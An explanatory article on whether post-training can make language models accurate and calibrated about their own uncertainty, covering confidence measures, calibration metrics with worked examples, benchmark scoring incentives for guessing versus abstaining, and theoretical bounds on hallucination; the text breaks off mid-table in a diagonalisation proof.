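# Can post-training make language models accurate and calibrated about their own uncertainty?

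## What it means for a model to know how sure it is, and how this is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have gone through further training. They answer many questions correctly, but they also produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

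A wrong answer does less harm if the model warns that it might be wrong. Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks correctness, its errors come with lower confidence, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers.

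*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, defines the probability that a model knows the answer to a question as the share of its answers that are right when it is asked that question many times. Under this working definition, which requires no theory of machine minds, a model knows how sure it is to the extent that it can predict that share.

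### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train these models in stages, of which pre-training is the first and largest. The model predicts each next word in a huge body of text, and its loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text, whether or not the continuation is true. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations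 and the calendar for 2009.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, using the same loss as in pre-training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This stage rewards the model for resembling the example answer, whether or not it had any basis for producing that answer itself.

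Preference training comes next. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then made the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute and does without the reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, measured against the model's starting point. Both methods reward a hedge or an assured tone only as far as the judges like it.

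The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use for mathematics, code and other work with checkable answers. In its correctness-only form, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise (Lee and Lee, 2026, *RL-ARC*). A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence earns 0, and so does "I don't know". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, also points out that RLVR can reinforce only attempts the model already makes.

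Not every model goes through every stage of post-training. The open OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whereas *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Because post-training covers several methods, a finding about one may not hold for another. None of the standard methods rewards a model for reporting its own chance of being right, so researchers who want that behaviour have to add a reward for it.

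### Three questions inside one

The question of whether post-training can cure hallucination has three parts. The first is whether the model makes fewer false statements. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, while another answers 55 correctly and 10 incorrectly and declines to answer the other 35. The second model makes a quarter as many false statements but scores lower on accuracy.

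A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which is separate from how accurate it is. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives 60% confidence for every answer is calibrated, even though 40 of its answers are wrong.

Better calibration does not give a model facts it never learned, such as Kalai's birthday. In these cases, a good response is to state very low confidence, abstain (decline to answer) or search an outside source.

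### Ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability that its output layer gives to the tokens of the answer. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities, so two tokens at 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4. Long answers therefore tend to score lower than short ones, and researchers often use the geometric mean instead (here 0.63). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that token probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction; the others require asking a question or making an interpretation.

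Token probability is easiest to interpret on multiple-choice tests, where one letter stands for the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated on these tests, provided the options were visible. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true, and reading the probability of the word "True", which they call P(True). They also trained a small extra output to produce P(IK), for "I know", which is the model's estimate of whether it can answer the question at all, before anyone proposes an answer.

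Stated confidence is simpler because the model is just prompted for an answer and a percentage. In ordinary conversation, users rarely ask for percentages, and the model instead hedges with phrases such as "I think" or "possibly".

A model's confidence can be measured by how often its repeated answers agree, without asking it to state how sure it is. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many replies to one question, use a second model to reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven replies in ten mean Paris, confidence is 70%. This can reveal guessing that a single reply hides. In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates with no sign of doubt, and only comparing them showed that it was guessing. The drawback is that generating several replies to each question takes more computation.

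Abstention is the least detailed measure of confidence, since it shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below some threshold. Developers can build it from the other signals. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers did not agree.

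Some of these readings concern one answer, and others concern all the possible answers. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve "confidence" for the chance that a specific answer is right and "uncertainty" for how widely the model's belief is spread over all answers. A model might put 40% on its best answer and 35% on one other, or 40% on its best answer and the rest across hundreds of others. Its confidence in the best answer is the same in both cases, but its uncertainty is greater in the second.

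### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, get the same five right, and differ only in confidence.

| Question | Right? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | no | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | yes | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | no | 60% | 50% | 85% |
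| 7 | no | 60% | 50% | 85% |
| 8 | yes | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 50% | 85% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is 0. Model A gave four answers at 90% confidence and got three right, a gap of 0.15. At 60% it got one of three right, a gap of 0.27, and at 20% it also got one of three right, a gap of 0.13. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.18.

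The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Model A's ten squared distances add up to 2.44, which gives it a Brier score of 0.24. Question 4 alone accounts for a third of that. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. If the real chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at q = p. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average and stating 100% scores 0.30.

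AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A gets 17.5 points from these pairs, so its AUROC is 17.5/25, or 0.70. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

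| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model C, renumbered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, because it assigns 50% to every answer and half of them are right. Model C is overconfident throughout. It is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 95% confidence and on 20% of those to which it assigns 85%. Even so, its scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than those of either other model. The last column replaces every 95% with 80% and every 85% with 20%. This reduces calibration error to zero and cuts the Brier score by more than half, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed.

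Real models differ in the same way. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Xie and colleagues measured similar AUROCs for Gemma 3 12B (0.82) and GLM-4 9B (0.83), with accuracies of 79% and 82%, but the ECE was 0.200 for Gemma and 0.025 for GLM. Renumbering also works on real models when the new numbers are fitted on a separate set of questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), renumbering reduced the ECE of stated confidence in four models from a range of 0.16 to 0.27 to at most 0.032. It did not change the gap in AUROC between stated confidence and the study's other confidence measure.

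So poor calibration is fairly easy to fix when discrimination is good, but rescaling can't fix poor discrimination, because the signal is missing. A training method that lowers ECE may only have rescaled the confidence scores without improving discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Their objection is reasonable, since someone who reads "95%" in a chat window has no way to convert it into the actual chance that the answer is correct.

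ECE has its own weaknesses, one of which is that it depends on how answers are binned. Putting all ten of Model A's answers into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.18 to 0.10, because underconfidence at the bottom of the confidence range cancels overconfidence at the top. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A single number cannot show that pattern, so a result that includes ECE, AUROC and accuracy is much more informative than one with ECE alone.

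### Why the readings disagree

A model generates a stated "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so the figure need not match the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Hu and colleagues describe a model whose prompt says a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The model repeats the 70% when asked, but its own probabilities of writing "heads" or "tails" don't match that figure.

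In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. These small models were simply asked for a percentage, so their results are a poor guide to the size of these gaps in the largest systems.

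How stated confidence and token probability compare also depends on the language and subject of the questions. Across the seven models in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Lee and Lee measured both in a Qwen3-8B model after reinforcement learning on mathematics that rewarded only correctness. On mathematics, token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.66 for stated confidence. On other kinds of questions, token probability was at chance (0.50) and stated confidence was barely above it (0.55).

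The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with five open models on four sets of questions. It kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The AUROC of token probability also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it did better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. A claim that one signal is better than the other therefore means little unless the prompt is known.

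### Two things called calibration

The word "calibrated" also has two senses in this field, and much of the dispute over post-training comes from confusing them.

In one sense, "calibrated" describes a next-word predictor whose probabilities match the frequencies of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) starts from the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Pre-training pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If a model gave some class of texts too much probability overall, scaling down the probability of that class would lower the training loss, so a well-trained model should have little such error left. This kind of calibration doesn't guarantee coherent text. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s and look only at the previous two words,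 are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly write gibberish.

The other sense of calibration concerns the confidence a model states to its user. Answers it labels 70% should be right 70% of the time. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a calibrated predictor completing "She was born on" should give each date a probability of about 1/365. That is the right forecast, but a chatbot that draws a date from it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, and will state the date as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday. The user sees none of the uncertainty in the token probabilities. To be calibrated in the second sense, the model would have to state a confidence well under 1%, and a cautious model would abstain.

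A model can also be badly calibrated without hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues imagine a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of human text. Kalai and colleagues use calibration in this sense when they write in their 2026 paper that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their claim is about predicting text rather than stating confidence, so it has no bearing on whether a model can report its doubts accurately.

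Agreement among a model's repeated answers falls between the two senses of knowing how sure it is. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, without being trained for it. But this kind of confidence only shows across many replies to the same question, so a user who gets one reply can't see it. Good calibration in a base model is therefore no evidence that a chatbot built from it will tell users when it is unsure. Likewise, if post-training makes token probabilities less calibrated, that does not prove that the model's stated confidence can't be made accurate.

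## The case that post-training can do it

Optimists about post-training accept that the standard methods leave models overconfident. They blame the rewards that developers chose and expect better rewards to produce better behaviour. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, based his argument on the difference between training a model to imitate other people's answers and scoring the model's own answers. Kalai and colleagues base theirs on how developers grade their models.

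### What imitation teaches

Schulman set out his argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. He treated a pre-trained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as a way to teach it how to turn those facts into answers. The technology site The Decoder reported two of his examples. In the first, the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact from pre-training, so by imitating the answer it learns to report what it knows. In the second, the data include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", but the pre-training text never mentioned that film. The model then learns to make up answers to such questions, even though the answer it was trained on is correct.

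Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model can lower its loss on the Han Solo example in two ways. It can memorise that one answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or it can learn to produce a plausible film title whenever a question asks for one. Developers want fine-tuning to generalise, but here that means teaching the model to make up answers. They can't just delete the harmful examples, because they can't tell what the model already knows. Training a model to copy a stronger chatbot's answers has the same problem, since the two models know different things. The copy learns to make up answers when only the chatbot knew them, and may learn to abstain from questions it could have answered but the chatbot couldn't.

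*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the problem in terms of probability. Suppose a person's answer x depends on some fact h that the person knows and the model does not. The best the model can do as an imitator is to average over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all values of h.

Sampling an answer from this average is equivalent to picking a value of h at random, using the probabilities the model assigns, and then writing what a person who had observed that value would write. A guessed birthday is therefore worded as firmly as a known one.

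Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can add the missing fact, so the model isn't learning to invent. That is true of the facts in the examples, but the model may still learn to invent answers to other questions. The other objection came from the InstructGPT paper, in which the supervised model made things up less often than both the base model and the models trained with reinforcement learning. That measurement covered tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt. Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, so the InstructGPT result doesn't refute it. Still, Goldberg goes slightly too far in calling the argument provable, because only experiments can show how far a model memorises and how far it picks up a habit of inventing.

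### What a reward can add

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and then gets a score. Suppose right answers score well and wrong ones score badly. The model scores well when it names the genre of *Star Wars*. If it invents a title for the Han Solo film, the title is usually wrong, so training makes such inventions less likely. Nobody has to list the facts the model knows, because the scores depend on what it can get right. An example answer written by someone else doesn't show what the model knows.

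Schulman proposed using supervised fine-tuning to show the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He relied on evidence that models can estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. Goldberg explains that the supervised stage has to come first because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. He suggests a very high reward for right answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, and warns that a model could learn to abstain too often.

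The size of these rewards determines whether the model learns to guess or abstain. Suppose it has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to guess. If an error instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model learns to abstain. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that reinforcement learning favours calibration because an overconfident or underconfident agent earns less reward. For the decision to answer or abstain, that holds only if errors are penalised.

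Schulman acknowledged that the rewards in use in 2023 fell short of this, so his argument supports a kind of reward that developers still had to build. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but not how much better, so it could not teach a model exactly when to decline to answer. The people who ranked the answers sometimes lacked the information to check them and rewarded what sounded right. Long answers were harder to judge, since a reply might contain a single error in 100 lines of code.

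### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain why models kept guessing even though researchers had found many ways to reduce hallucination. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining is never the best choice. The test-taker knows that at least one of the possible answers is right, so the probabilities it assigns to them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be above 0. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores 0, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

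Benchmarks influence training because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. A new method that makes a model abstain when it is unsure usually lowers the model's accuracy, so the method looks worse. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, because the training reward scores answers the same way the benchmark does.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the larger collections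 behind these leaderboards include some tests that credit "I don't know", but the ten were among those that developers quoted when they released models.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that another hallucination benchmark would help much, because models would still lose points for abstaining on nearly every other test. They compare hallucination with chatbots' habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which a single test can eliminate because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on any other test. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead.

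Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the errors of calibrated next-word predictors, but they hold that it makes hallucination inevitable only for base models, because a post-trained model can always abstain. Santosh Vempala said in a talk on this work that nothing in principle stops post-training from reducing hallucination to zero. That is true, but a model that always answers "I don't know" would meet that standard. Kalai and colleagues make a more useful claim in their post for OpenAI, that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that can't read Māori can still decline a question in Māori. Cases of partial ability are harder, such as a model that can read some Māori and has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

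### How much an error should cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold t is 0, and the model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer when L = 1, for an expected gain of 0.2, and abstain when L = 3, because answering would bring an expected loss of 0.6.

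A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering scores p on average, so the model should again answer only when p > t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) = −L for an error. The best decision is therefore always the same under both schemes.

The penalty can change which model scores higher. In their post, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the published rates.

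| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score, L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score, L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score, L = 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the ranking, because the newer model gives 2 fewer right answers but 49 fewer wrong ones. When the penalty L is 1 or 3, however, both models score worse than one that never answers. The newer model was right on 22 of the 48 questions it answered (46%), just short of the 50% it needed to break even at L = 1.

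### Telling the model the rule

The right penalty for an error depends on the use. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and developers can reasonably dispute the choice. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, in which the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. One model can then do best under every penalty, by guessing when errors aren't penalized and abstaining when the penalty is high.

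Stating the rule also helps show whether a model scored low because it abstained or because it didn't know the answers. In a new run on SimpleQA with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 16.0% and o4-mini's was 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had scored lower because it abstained, and it knew at least as much as o4-mini.

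The main experiment used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, the two-answer check described earlier. The questions came from SimpleQA, and each model judged whether its own two answers agreed. The table shows the check's effect under the ordinary prompt. The error rates are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1, so rounding may shift them by a point.

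| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

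The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The check now improved every model's score at every threshold. At L = 1, for example, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. The gains at L = 0 were only one or two points and came from a different procedure. Abstaining was pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The check therefore helped at every threshold partly because the researchers changed it to suit the rule.

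Telling the models the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but they still answered far too often. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, even though it had been told to answer only when more than 75% confident.

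### Whether a better incentive is enough

The experiment changed prompts and scoring but didn't train any models. It shows that accuracy scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but a model may be unable to estimate its chance of being right even when scoring rewards it for doing so. An error penalty might then teach it only to refuse more often.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found this pattern in small open models. Moon used the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues to test 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less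 than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

Moon also tested whether poor estimates were the cause. The prompt gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the rule for deciding whether to answer or abstain. Even with no estimating to do, the models made choices that barely depended on the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with four different thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on.

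The evidence from larger models is more favourable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate, with a correlation of −0.97 across 14 confidence levels. Confidence also predicted whether the model would abstain when no threshold was stated. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38.6%, which would be the right cut-off for a penalty of about 0.63 points per wrong answer. It had a usable confidence estimate and acted on it, but its cut-off was too low for users who would set a higher penalty.

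The SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined to answer were also mostly ones it would have got wrong. Under the ordinary prompt, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When prompted to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but gained only 6 right answers, a success rate of roughly 9%. That figure is approximate because some of its answers may have changed between the two prompts, but it is far below 43%.

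There is also a mathematical reply to the objection. A single penalty teaches only whether the chance of being right is above or below one cut-off, but training can vary the penalty. Suppose the threshold t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever t is below its confidence q. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the scheme that pays t for abstaining, its average score is

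qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (q − y)²].

The last term, (q − y)², is the Brier score, so for a given answer the model does best on average by setting q to the true chance that the answer is right. Moon notes that, more generally, proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. Rewarding good decisions across all thresholds therefore amounts to rewarding accurate confidence, even if the model never states a percentage.

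This reward can sharpen an internal signal that separates what a model knows from what it doesn't, but it can't create one. If a model is right half the time and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best policy is to refuse every question at a threshold of 75% and answer every question at 25%. Moon's small models were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, so at a threshold of 75% refusing every question would have scored higher than the choices they made under the plain rule. The optimists' claim that post-training can produce useful answers as well as fewer errors therefore depends on models having such a signal.

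## The case that post-training cannot be relied on

Sceptics doubt that better rewards are enough. Some rely on proofs that language models must make errors. Others argue that nothing ties a model's stated confidence to the process that produced its answer. They would rather estimate a model's uncertainty from outside.

### Why a good predictor invents facts

The best-known proof comes from Kalai and Vempala, who also helped make the optimists' case. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a woman having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a fair probability. But nearly every such sentence a model makes up will be false.

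In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Take a set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. Half the items in the test come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

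error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/E cut-off and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 arises for both kinds of mistake on the test. When the model accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. When the model rejects valid texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does, so if V/E is small, errors must take up nearly all of that probability. The total is twice the share of the test made up of rejected valid texts, because the training text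 supplies only half the test items.

### From unseen facts to facts seen once

The bound matters when valid texts are hard to recognise. A model misclassifies few misspellings because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues point out in the supplement to their paper that a model's output cannot depend on a date it never saw, so we can imagine the true date being drawn at random after training. The model therefore misclassifies, on average, half the test items about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. Doubling that half gives an error rate roughly equal to the share of birthday statements that concern these people.

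Nobody can directly count the facts that a body of text leaves out, but the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the text to estimate how often those facts would come up in further statements. The estimate is the fraction of statements in the text whose fact appears exactly once. To see why this works, suppose N + 1 birthday notices arrive in random order. The last one is about a new person only if that person appears in no other notice. Every notice is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is about a new person equals the expected fraction of notices about people who appear once.

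Now suppose that a training set contains a billion birthday statements and that 20% of them give a birthday found nowhere else in it. About 20% of new birthday statements would then concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A calibrated model writes about such people equally often and picks the wrong date 364 times in 365, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements are false. The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

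error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about one percentage point, leaving 18.9% minus δ. With only a million they take off 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small collections of facts. The people who appear once are not the source of these errors, since the model may have memorised their birthdays. They only indicate how many others are missing.

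The bound is close to the best possible. A model that memorises every date it sees and guesses evenly among the rest is calibrated and has an error rate of about 20%. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated predictor produces the phrase only as often as it appears in that text.

The bound barely applies to facts that appear many times. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, but they have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store these facts poorly. The original proof also assumes that no missing fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound, which drops part of this assumption, becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*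 (2025) examined the relationship in practice and found that the weights on facts seen once and on miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data. The theory is therefore a better guide to which facts models will invent than to exact rates.

### How abstention escapes the bound

Suppose post-training teaches the model in the birthday example to answer "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday is missing from the data and to give the right date for everyone else. The model now makes no errors, but the theorem still holds because δ has risen to 20%. In the training text, 20% of statements give a date for one of the people with missing birthdays, and the model never does. The bound therefore limits only models that stay calibrated as predictors of text, and post-trained models don't have to stay calibrated in that sense.

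But to abstain on the right questions, the model has to recognise which birthdays it never learned, and the theorem gives no reason to think it can or can't.

### Proofs that every model makes errors

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that is right about everything. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that eventually returns an output for any text it is given. The truth is another computable function, with exactly one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the truth for at least one input, however much training it gets.

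The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works by listing all the models in one direction and all the questions in the other, then defining the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second on the second, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
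| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

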